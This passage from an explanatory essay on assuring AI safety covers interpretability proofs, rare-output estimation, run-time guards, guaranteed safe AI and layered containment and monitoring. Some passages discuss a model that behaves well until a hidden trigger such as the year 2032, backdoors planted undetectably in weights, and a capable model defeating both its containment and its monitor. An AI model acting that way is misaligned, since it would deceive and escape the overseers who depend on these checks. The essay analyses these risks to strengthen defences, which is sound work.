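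*Quick Paper Review* grants that some theory will probably emerge but is less convinced that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer argues that theorists have mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew, and that developers could have found μP by experiment or from toy models. Engineers also told the reviewer that academic theory had not helped them with language models, though such conversations are weak evidence. The most damaging criticism for safety claims is that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm that a particular network has learned, and so cannot be a rigorous tool for auditing it.

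Simon and colleagues largely accept this division of labour. They compare their own theory, learning mechanics, to physics. They compare mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network by the computations its weights carry out, to biology. They place a kind of psychology, the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals, at a level above both. Learning mechanics, they say, is the furthest from this level, and most safety claims about language models are made at this level.

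Their proposal for safety is therefore partly indirect. Interpretability researchers often assume that a mechanism sits in an identifiable part of the network and that only a few mechanisms are active at once. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold, which would help anyone basing a safety claim on a mechanism found in the weights.

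## Reading a mechanism out of the weights

Mechanistic interpretability is the most direct answer to the objection that nobody designed the weights. Its researchers study a trained network as engineers would study the railway program whose documents burned. They work out what each part does and hope to recover the trace a designer would have written down.

A feature is a pattern in a network's internal numbers that corresponds to something people can name, such as "this number is large". A circuit is a set of weights that computes one feature from others or turns features into an answer. A description of a circuit may fit the data by accident, so researchers test it with causal interventions. They change an internal value, often by setting it to zero, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

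### A network that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, explained one small network almost completely. The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is trained to output the largest. It is a transformer with a single layer that contains only attention, the operation that averages over tokens. They trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, and on average a copy answered 99.92% of all possible sequences correctly.

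Because the network is so simple, Gross and colleagues could multiply its weight matrices together into a few tables with a row and a column for each number. One table gives the attention each number receives, which depends almost entirely on the number's size. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. Another table shows that attending to a number raises that number's own score about 22 points above a typical other score. The network therefore attends mostly to the largest number and copies it.

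When the input is 10, 21, 20 and 5, the network puts about 77% of its attention on 21, 23% on 20 and almost none on 10 or 5. By the averages in the tables, copying then puts 21 ahead of 20 by roughly 0.77 × 22 − 0.23 × 22, or 12 points. When the input is 21, 20, 20 and 20, the three copies of 20 receive 47% of the attention, and the lead shrinks to about 1.5 points.

Two other parts of the network seemed unimportant. One makes attention depend on a number's position in the sequence. When Gross and colleagues set it to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The other is a direct path from the last number to the scores, with entries of about 2.5 points. Entries of that size are negligible when the lead is 12 points but could change the answer when it is 1.5.

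The explanation also fails for the smallest numbers. In a typical copy of the network, attending to a number below about 7 does not reliably raise that number's score more than any other number's. Only 2,401 of the 16.8 million possible sequences consist entirely of such numbers, so this hardly affects accuracy. But a safety claim might concern exactly these kinds of rare inputs, and high average accuracy would not reveal a problem with them.

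The network learned this mechanism without anyone designing it, and a reviewer can now trace the requirement to the parts that carry it out. The mechanism also stayed the same across retraining, in all 151 copies. Other tasks are less convenient. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines networks trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face: on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Earlier researchers had found a network that places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five o'clock is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is 60 after a full turn, or two o'clock.

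Other networks learned the "Pizza" method, which uses the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the line through one o'clock and seven o'clock, so the line gives the answer. This method has trouble with opposite numbers such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. Two networks with equally good test scores can therefore have different weak points. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that the method a network learns depends on the strength of its attention relative to its other layers, and that some networks learn more complicated procedures. The paper also shows how to sort trained networks by method automatically, which would help a developer who has to recheck the mechanism after every retraining.

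### Turning the explanation into a proof

Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether an explanation can make a proof shorter. Running the largest-number network on all 16.8 million sequences establishes its exact accuracy, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Each number added to the sequence multiplies the cases by 64, so this method is infeasible for sequences of 20 numbers.

A compact proof uses the structure of attention to reduce the number of cases it must check. Attention averages what the individual numbers contribute, and an average can't be worse than its worst term. If the network answers 40 on the sequences 12, 40, 12, 7 and 33, 40, 33, 7, it will also answer 40 on 12, 40, 33, 7. The proof therefore only has to consider the largest number, the last number and one other, which gives at most about 262,000 combinations, however long the sequence. Since position hardly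 affects the answer, the proof also assumes the worst order in each case instead of checking every order.

Still shorter proofs avoid listing even these combinations. Because small numbers receive almost no attention, these proofs put all numbers well below the largest into one group and assume that the sequence contains the most harmful of them. All the proofs, long and short, assume the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves open.

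| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proven, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two of the tables by simple patterns | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Same, with the cheapest limit on what the patterns miss | 2 million | 28.3% |

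Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network and proved less, partly because they combined worst cases that cannot happen together, as interval arithmetic does. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts. When the largest number is 30, the parts are 0 and 10, and when it is 50, they are 10 and 0. The sum is 10 in both cases, but a proof that minimises each part separately gets a lower bound of 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the average of one part into the other before minimising. Without that step, a proof of about the same length would give 34.9% instead of the 70.2% in the table.

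These proofs are sound because the calculation gives a valid lower limit on accuracy for any weights. A mistaken explanation leads to a weak guarantee but not a false one, so the strength of the guarantee measures the quality of the explanation. Among networks tested with the same type of proof, those whose attention table was closest to a single pattern tended to get the best guarantees. Mohseni and colleagues complained that nobody had shown interpretability methods to be complete, and compact proofs partly answer this by measuring how much an explanation misses.

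The compact proofs are still far from supporting a strong safety claim. The network errs on about 0.08% of sequences, but the best of these proofs shows only that it errs on at most 4.7%, almost 60 times the actual rate. The network is also tiny, and the property, "output the largest number", is easy to state exactly.

### Small errors that nobody can explain

According to Gross and colleagues, the main obstacle to larger proofs is compounding structureless errors. The attention table is the product of four weight matrices, each of which is roughly a simple pattern plus small, irregular leftovers. Replacing the finished table with its pattern introduces little error. Replacing each of the four matrices with its pattern would make the proof shorter, but the proof must then allow for the worst possible combination of the four sets of leftovers. The resulting limit on the error was orders of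 magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

A simple sum has the same problem. Suppose a calculation contains a thousand small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.3. A proof that uses only the size of the errors must allow for a total of 10. A tighter bound requires a reason why the signs do not all agree, and there may be none beyond the fact that nothing made them agree. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors in neural networks stay small from layer to layer. If they are right, worst-case proofs by this method would get weaker with every layer, even for a network that researchers understand well.

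### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest aiming for guarantees about the typical case instead. This is the main line of research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, which describes its aim as combining mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. ARC's researchers look for heuristic arguments, which derive a quantity step by step from the structure of a calculation and fill the gaps with reasonable assumptions. The main assumption is that things are independent unless there is a known reason why they are not. For the thousand errors, a heuristic argument assumes the signs are independent and estimates a total of about 0.3. The estimate is usually good, but it can be wrong, and you can't tell from the argument itself when it is.

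The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also distinguishes such estimates from tests. The rule in its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Its example is estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose somebody checks a million of them at random and finds that 500,600 do. A tester would estimate 50.06%. Someone making a heuristic argument would presume that even and odd are equally likely and that the result for one number is unrelated to the result for the next. They would then correct only for the numbers checked, which include 600 more than an even split would give. Spread over a billion numbers, that excess raises the estimate from 50% to 50.00006%. The second estimate is far better if the presumption holds, but could be badly wrong if the numbers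 have some hidden pattern.

An estimate derived from the weights could in principle give the probability of a failure that no test has ever produced. This is useful for safety claims because tests and generalisation bounds cannot establish a failure rate below one over the number of cases. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Until then, only inspecting the weights or running a test that convincingly imitates 2032 could reveal the problem.

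### Rare outputs in small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The models were given random strings, such as unconnected English words or scraps of Python code, and each method estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next token. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found these rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion strings, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so few that ordinary sampling would almost always miss the token.

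Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in testing, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs some token only when the input contains two rare words, which happens once in 100 million inputs. If the tester makes each word a thousand times more frequent, the pair appears about once in a hundred inputs, and the tester weights each occurrence by one millionth. This works only if the tester can find inputs that trigger the behaviour.

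Activation extrapolation doesn't need such inputs. Wu and Hilton's main version splits the model's last internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes the parts are independent, so any first part could occur with any second part. The 65,536 runs therefore give 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token.

Both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling tended to do better than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton remain more interested in extrapolation because importance sampling is essentially a search for failures, which developers already do when they train a model on prompts that made it fail. For the 2032 model, that search could find no failures at all.

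In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found two weaknesses in this work. First, the scoring rule failed when a method estimated a probability of zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in real use. Second, uncorrelated parts need not be independent, and in these models, presuming independence mostly made rare events look more likely than they are.

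Parulekar and Liu's alternative estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. To estimate a probability of one in 100 million, for example, it could keep the tenth of internal states that come closest to producing the token, generate variations on them, keep the closest tenth of those, and repeat until it has multiplied eight factors of one tenth. When the score treated overestimates and underestimates alike, this method beat extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, extrapolation could win because it tends to overestimate. Overestimates are less dangerous in a safety claim, so the method with the larger bias may be the better choice. But overestimating on a few small models doesn't guarantee that extrapolation will also overestimate on a large one.

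All these experiments concern a single token, a model that always picks its top choice, and strings of unrelated words. None of these conditions holds when we estimate how often a chatbot gives real users workable nerve-agent instructions.

### Predicting a network without running it

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which the *ARC progress update* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. ARC's main result so far is in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP is a plain network, with layers of neurons and no attention. The paper estimates the average value of each output when the inputs are random numbers that follow a bell curve.

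A line of algebra gives the average output of one neuron. If its two inputs are independent and each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the weighted sum of the inputs follows the same bell curve, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The average output after ReLU is therefore 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to get within 0.006 of that.

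Deeper in the network, the totals no longer follow an exact bell curve, and neurons that share inputs become correlated. Wu and colleagues track the neurons' average values from layer to layer, along with correlations between pairs and, for more accuracy, quantities that describe groups of three or four neurons. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficient width, their best method reaches the same accuracy as sampling with n times fewer operations, where n is the width. The proof assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial to its total instead of ReLU, but experiments with ReLU agreed with the result. For networks 256 neurons wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

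The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network to output only whether a total exceeded 3, and estimated how often it did. Using the same number of operations as 5,695 sampled runs, the method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. Sampling with that many runs does worse than guessing zero.

These networks are untrained, with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. ARC expects the inductive step, which would extend the result through training, to be much harder. In a random network, relationships among large groups of neurons are faint, and the method can ignore most of them. Training strengthens some of them, and those make the network useful or dangerous. ARC hopes to give the estimator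 advice about which relationships to track and to update that advice with every step of training, but it has no working version. Operation counts also make the method look faster than it is, since it often took longer than sampling on an actual computer.

ARC and AIcrowd, which runs machine-learning contests, are offering outsiders $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks. According to the contest page, the published methods break down as depth grows. The current networks are 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and submissions close on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, ARC also reports estimates that compete with sampling on other random problems, including counting the solutions of logic puzzles like the ones that make verification hard.

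Wu and colleagues repeat a bold conjecture that reasoning about a network's mechanism can match any other way of estimating its behaviour, provided the estimator also has a record of how training produced the weights. They point out that, if this is true, one could estimate well how often one chess network beats another from the rules and the two networks' strategies, without having them play.

### What remains unexplained in large models

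The tables that explain the largest-number network do not carry over to a large language model, where a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second network to rewrite a layer's activity as a short list of features from a large dictionary. People can make sense of many of these features, and changing them can shift the model's output in the expected direction. But the rewriting is approximate and leaves some of the layer's activity unexplained, and the circuits that connect the features add further approximations.

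Even a small unexplained share of a model's behaviour is large compared with the failure rates that the strongest safety claims permit. Suppose an explanation reproduced a model's behaviour in 99.9% of conversations, and the permitted failure rate were one in a million. The other 0.1% would be a thousand times larger than that rate, and all the failures could be in it.

ARC's standard for an explanation is quantitative, and large models are still unexplained by that standard. *Returning to ARC*, by ARC's executive director, gives the example of testing GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, on randomly generated mathematics problems. Anyone can run the model to measure how many it solves, but nobody can calculate that number from the weights, and the director sees no hope of doing so any time soon.

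Researchers disagree about whether this will change. *Returning to ARC* describes two bets. The first is that every such result has an explanation in principle. ARC's director thinks this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained calculations that surprised them. The second, riskier bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it, so that a search like the one that trains a network could also find the explanation. The director thinks this is less than 50% likely, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, another ARC researcher admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into advice, and says that continued failure to do so would be a huge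 red flag.

Gross and colleagues' suspicion that some errors have no short explanation conflicts with the first bet less than it seems to. ARC does not need a reason why random leftovers cancel, because it handles them by presuming independence. The disagreement is over how much of a trained network is random leftovers. If much of its behaviour depends on a great many small, specific facts, the advice might have to be almost as long as the weights. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses one such fact, that "Obama" follows "Barack". An explanation has to assume this fact, because it doesn't follow from the arithmetic. The hope is that a well-chosen training procedure for explanations would settle which facts to accept, as ordinary training does for the model.

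### Networks that start out legible

Developers could avoid much of this work if a network were understandable from the start. The hand-written network that picks the smaller of two distance estimates was understandable until further training altered one of its weights. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same problem in networks for image textures. Designers can lay out a network so that, with suitable weights, it carries out a known algorithm step by step. Standard training then changes the weights, and the network generally no longer carries out that algorithm or any other that somebody can state. The paper calls this the algorithmic alignment gap and concludes that designers have to control both the layout and how the weights change during training.

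Such control already exists for simpler properties. Certified training keeps image classifiers easy to verify, but they lose a good deal of accuracy. A legible language model might have a similar loss in performance, and the texture networks offer little evidence either way.

### Judging a recovered mechanism

Judged against the Overarching Properties, a recovered mechanism can replace only part of the missing design history. It doesn't help establish Intent, because a mechanism describes what a network does and people still have to decide what it should do. ARC's plan has the same gap. It needs a mathematical function that scores the model's behaviour as good or bad, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls this the most neglected part of the agenda.

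Mechanisms help most with Correctness. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" explains why the small network answers correctly on sequences nobody tested, and the compact proof turns that explanation into a guarantee. A reviewer could also use the mechanism to predict failures, such as the one on the sequence 21, 20, 20, 20.

Showing that a network is harmless requires accounting for the parts that the mechanism doesn't explain. If setting a component to zero leaves average accuracy unchanged, the component rarely matters, but it may still sometimes do harm. Compact proofs cover every case by assuming that everything unexplained takes its worst possible value. As the proofs leave more unexamined, the proven accuracy falls, from 95.3% to 28.3% in the table above. In a network with many layers, compounding errors would probably reduce it to zero.

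Heuristic estimates avoid that collapse by assuming that the remainder is random, but this assumption is least safe in the cases where a safety claim most depends on it. There is no reason to expect leftover errors in arithmetic to be correlated, but training selects weights for their joint effect, and a model trained to look good might have learned something that shows only in rare circumstances. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts ordinary sampling for facts about users, such as how often they ask for help with homework, because nothing has optimised those facts to deceive anyone, but it calls for careful dissection of the weights. Its argument for sampling does not extend to attackers, who choose their prompts to get past the model's defences.

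Theorists have also shown, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone could plant a behaviour in a network so that no efficient inspection of the finished weights would find it. ARC proposes to address this by watching training and recording structure as it forms. That would help a developer, but not a customer who receives only the finished weights.

Interpretability is therefore better at finding unwanted behaviour than at ruling it out. If researchers discover that the pedestrian detector has a circuit that depends on the stripes of a zebra crossing, which was not among its requirements, the developers can collect more pictures and retrain it. If they find no such circuit, the stripes may still affect the detector's answer through the part of the network that nobody has explained.

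## Resting the claim on the system around the network

An engineer who cannot rule out that a pedestrian detector relies on the stripes of a zebra crossing can still fit the car with a separate, radar-based emergency brake. If the brake works, the car stops in time whatever the detector outputs. The safety claim then rests on the brake and doesn't require an explanation of the network.

### Dependability and trustworthiness

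Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach the dependability perspective. In its pure form, the safety argument does not rely on the network, only on conventionally engineered parts that people understand almost completely. In the trustworthiness perspective, developers justify confidence in the network itself by how they trained, analysed, tested or restricted it. Verifiers, generalisation bounds, learning mechanics and interpretability all support this kind of argument. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, and most real safety arguments lie between them.

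Engineers distinguish a fault, a defect in a component, from a failure, a departure from the system's intended behaviour. They can try to build a system without faults, or they can accept that faults exist and stop them from causing failures. Aircraft software relies mainly on the first strategy. Bloomfield and Rushby think developers cannot use it for neural networks, because training does not give them the understanding it requires.

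Bloomfield and Rushby also expect a network's serious faults to be numerous and individually rare, which makes them hard to remove by testing. They illustrate this with an example from the car-safety specialist Phil Koopman. One program has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 billion uses. Both programs fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, testers have probably seen every fault in the first program but only about 1% of those in the second. Fixing those faults makes the first program almost perfect but leaves the second almost as dangerous as before. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to resemble the second program, with minor failures becoming rarer while serious ones hardly decline, but they offer no measurements to support this forecast.

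### How a guard works

A guard is a separate component that checks the network's outputs at run time and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. It needs an envelope, a set of conditions that engineers know to be safe. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an AI system flies a drone, which counts as safe while it stays inside a permitted block of airspace.

Suppose the drone never exceeds 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 m/s² even in the strongest wind in which it may fly. Stopping then takes 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres. If the guard needs up to half a second to react, the drone covers another 10 metres, and the navigation system may be wrong by 5 metres. The guard therefore has to act 65 metres before the boundary. It works like this:

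1. A conventional navigation system gives the guard the drone's position several times a second.
2. The guard calculates the distance to the boundary.
3. If the distance is more than 65 metres, the guard passes the network's steering command to the motors.
4. Otherwise it discards the command, and a conventional guidance system brakes the drone to a hover.

The claim that the drone stays inside its airspace now rests on a braking distance, a navigation error and a short program. Developers can retrain the network every day without affecting that claim. The braking distance is also a first principle in Donnell's sense, like the capacitor's melting temperature.

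The guard has its own risks. Somebody may jam the navigation signal, or the drone may have too little battery left to hover. The guard needs its own computer, or strict separation on a shared one, so that a crash in the network's software cannot disable it. The drone can still hit a building inside the permitted airspace.

Nuclear plants use the same idea on a larger scale. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a plant's protection system shuts the reactor down if pressure, temperature, neutron flux or coolant flow crosses its limit. The system does not follow the reactor core in detail.

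### When two barriers fail together

Sandia's designers reach one failure in a million by combining two barriers that each fail once in a thousand uses. A developer could reach the same figure this way only if the barriers fail independently.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that also defeats the other, such as a power cut. That cause occurs once in 10,000 uses. The remaining failures coincide less than once in a million uses, so both barriers fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. Adding a third barrier exposed to the same cause would leave that rate about the same. Even if only one failure in a thousand has a common cause, both barriers fail together about twice in a million uses.

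Barriers can also fail together without sharing any part, because some situations are hard for all of them. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each of two barriers fails in a tenth of those and never elsewhere. Each barrier then fails once in a thousand uses. Both fail in 1% of the hard situations, so the combined rate is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000 again. An attacker who can bring about hard situations at will gets past both barriers once in a hundred attempts.

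Testing the barriers separately cannot reveal this, and testing them as a pair again requires the three million clean trials needed for a claim of one in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that no feasible method can validate independence to the degree that strong claims need.

A guard simple enough to have no faults offers a way around the problem. Suppose engineers examine the guard thoroughly and put the chance of any fault in its design at one in a thousand. Leaving hardware breakdowns aside, the system can fail only if the network fails and the guard has a fault. If the network fails once in a thousand uses, the chance of the system failing on a given use is one in a million, even assuming that a faulty guard never works when the network needs it. This calculation requires the engineers' doubt about the guard's design to be unrelated to how often the network fails, but it doesn't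 require the two components to fail on different inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby call such guards "possibly perfect" and say they allow very strong claims about the whole system.

The argument still depends partly on the network, which must fail no more than once in a thousand uses. Ordinary testing can support that rate. But if an attacker can make the network fail at will, that factor drops out of the calculation, and the claim can be no stronger than the engineers' one-in-a-thousand doubt about the guard allows.

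### Guards that have to perceive the world

A drone's position comes from a conventional instrument, but a self-driving car's guard has to know whether someone is standing in the road. Bloomfield and Rushby split what such a system needs into a domain model, which describes how things move and how fast a car can brake, and a local model, which lists what is currently around the car. Engineers can write and check the domain model, but the local model usually comes from trained networks that interpret data from cameras and other sensors. A guard that relies on the local model can approve a dangerous action because of the same error that led the main system to propose it.

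In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle, "other" and unknown object, so it never worked out a path for her. A perfect braking rule that used the same local model would have had no path to act on either. Bloomfield and Rushby note that carmakers have since adopted better ways of combining sensors, but nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

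One remedy is to limit the conditions until a crude sensor is enough. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby consider automatic emergency braking, which can work from radar and simple control laws. They think engineers can strongly assure it for a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. They call such a set a micro-ODD, after "operational design domain", the range of conditions in which a system may operate. A car could switch between several guards, each for its own micro-ODD, but the argument then assumes that some component reliably recognises which conditions apply. That component may itself need machine learning, though for a much easier task.

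Narrow guards also leave many kinds of accident uncovered. One American study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. In tests, the American Automobile Association found existing emergency brakes somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions. A sudden stop can also cause an accident behind the car.

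Designers can instead add a second learned system that differs from the first in its sensors, layout or training data. If the two failed independently, their failure probabilities could be multiplied, but the hard situations described above make independence an unsafe assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use the second system only to reduce how often the emergency brake has to act. In their example, the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, and at close range the emergency brake would stop the car abruptly. A second system that treats every unidentified object as a possible hazard would have changed lanes earlier. If it removes nine in ten of the emergency stops, passengers will tolerate the rest. If the second system fails, the ride is rougher, but the safety claim still holds because it rests on the brake. The brake must therefore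 cover every serious hazard, and no conventional emergency brake does so in city driving.

Perception matters less when the network produces something that a conventional program can check in full. The network may propose a timetable, a plan or a piece of software, and a checker tests it against stated rules. If the check fails, the network receives the error report and tries again. The check does not depend on how the result was produced, so the checker can be the only part that needs assurance. This assumes that the rules capture what people want and that the checker can handle whatever the network proposes. A simulator built for symmetrical aeroplanes, for instance, may be unable to model one with wings of unequal length.

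Designers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by changing the task. A driverless shuttle bus that shares its route with traffic needs elaborate perception, but one that runs on its own fenced track does not.

### Claims with an envelope and harms without one

Conventional guards work where the dangerous event has to pass through a few quantities that ordinary instruments or programs can read:

| Claim | What the guard reads | Fallback | What the claim leaves out |
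|---|---|---|---|
| The drone stays inside its airspace | Position | Brake to a hover | Collisions inside the airspace |
| The reactor stays within its limits | Pressure, temperature, flux, flow | Shut down | The risks of the shutdown itself |
| The car does not hit an object ahead on a highway | Radar distance and closing speed | Emergency braking | Collisions from the side or behind |
| The program has a stated property | The program and a proof | Reject the program | Whether the property is the right one |
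| The AI agent spends at most £500 | The amount of each payment | Refuse the payment | Whether the purchase was sensible |

The last two rows show that guards can support some claims about language models. If the model can act only through a payment system that rejects payments above a set limit, the limit holds however the model behaves.

The claim that a chatbot will not give workable nerve-agent instructions has no such envelope. The harm lies in the meaning of the text, so an attacker can evade a program that searches for forbidden words by using others. The same words can also be harmless in one context and dangerous in another. In a milder example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a guard checking a request to rewrite some text cannot determine whether the user is improving their English or hiding plagiarism, because the answer lies outside the conversation.

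A system's safety is easier to argue for when its purpose is narrow. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a system for medical advice has no reason to pass questions about chemical weapons to its network. If patients choose from fifty prepared questions, nobody can type in a disguised request, and testers can examine all fifty answers. A program can also partly check for a few harms. To look for racial bias in a loan system, it can submit the same application several times, changing only the stated race, and compare the decisions. This check misses bias that works through something correlated with race, such as a postcode.

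For a general-purpose chatbot, the available guard is usually another network that reads the conversation and labels it safe or dangerous. Such a guard adds little if it fails on the same prompts as the model. In the jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues, even models that shared neither data nor a training run tended to fail on the same prompts. The experiment tested only chat models, not separate classifiers, but it gives little support for multiplying the model's and the guard's failure rates as if they were independent. Filters built into the model are weaker still as a second barrier, because they share its weights.

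Companies can also have people supervise the network. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend to either ignore it or trust it completely.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious plan that extends the logic of the guard to powerful AI systems in general. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. It may omit detail, but it must include every future effect that bears on safety and should err on the side of caution where feasible. The specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either by a proof or by a sound upper limit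 on the probability of a violation. Closed-loop proofs for small aircraft controllers already have this structure.

Suppose an AI system decides when the electric cars in a street of 100 houses may charge. The transformer that supplies the street can carry 400 kilowatts, and each charger draws 7. In the world model, each house uses at most 2 kilowatts for everything else, or 200 in total. The specification limits the load to 400 kilowatts. The verifier therefore accepts only plans that charge at most 28 cars at once, because 200 + 28 × 7 = 396. The proof is sound and does not involve the neural network's weights. But if the residents install heat pumps and each house uses 3 kilowatts on a cold evening, an accepted plan can load the transformer with 496 kilowatts.

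Bloomfield and Rushby's main criticism concerns errors of this kind. They find that the proposal addresses only three of their eight steps for engineering a critical system: the description of the environment, the safety requirements and the verification. The missing steps include searching for hazards and checking that the requirements remove all of them. They report that no modern aircraft accident came from a failure of verification. They trace all of these accidents to the requirements, as with the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the effects of a single faulty sensor. If that pattern carries over to AI, better proofs would strengthen the step that already fails least. Bloomfield and Rushby allow that the proposal may include the other steps implicitly, but elsewhere they call it speculative.

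To prove that a chatbot's answers will not lead to a poisoning, the world model would have to predict what every reader might do with them. A developer can avoid modeling readers by specifying the text instead of its consequences, but then needs an exact definition of dangerous text.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. ARIA originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI agents, and to offer guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme had three parts: a language and tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning that would use those tools, and applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA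 funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams worked on applications. One, SAGEflex, aimed to write safety specifications for AI that coordinates car chargers, heat pumps and batteries on the electricity grid.

The plan has since changed. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and broaden its tools instead, because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists the machine-learning part as cancelled. In 2026 ARIA turned the applications part mainly towards cybersecurity and reported that Dalrymple had become the programme's technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the programme now aims to build an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified products.

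ARIA says its conviction in the original vision is unchanged, but in practice the programme has moved towards outputs that a conventional checker can verify. Software suits this approach because its specification concerns the program's own behaviour, so the world model can be small. A toolkit that made verified software easy to produce would also help anyone who builds guards. It would not by itself provide a guarantee for an AI system that advises the public or acts in an environment nobody has modelled.

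### Layers around a frontier model

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that, apart from guaranteed safe AI, none of the company and government safety frameworks they examined mentioned guards or defence in depth (several different layers of protection). More recent practice is closer to what they recommend. In a September 2026 post on safety cases for frontier training, OpenAI combined alignment training, containment and monitoring.

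These layers fall at different points on Bloomfield and Rushby's spectrum. Alignment training tries to produce a network that does not attempt harm, so relying on it means making a claim about the weights. Containment limits what the network can reach. It comes closest to a conventional guard, because a computer with no outside connection cannot send anything over the internet, whatever software it runs. Monitoring tracks what the model does, and it depends on learned perception when the monitor is another model.

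Shared failures raise the risk here too. Suppose, for illustration, that a model attempts something harmful in one task in a thousand, containment fails to stop one attempt in a thousand, and the monitor misses one in a thousand. If all three are independent, harm occurs once in a billion tasks. If a tenth of the attempts that get past containment also escape the monitor for the same reason, harm occurs about once in ten million tasks.

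That assumption is harder to defend for a capable model than for a bomb in a fire. Heat reaches the capacitor and the switch according to physical laws and does not adapt to the design. A model that can find a weakness in its containment may also be able to find one in its monitor, so the same ability could defeat both layers. Developers can reduce this risk by making containment as simple and conventional as possible, so that it has few or no faults for the model to find.

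### The reply from the trustworthiness side

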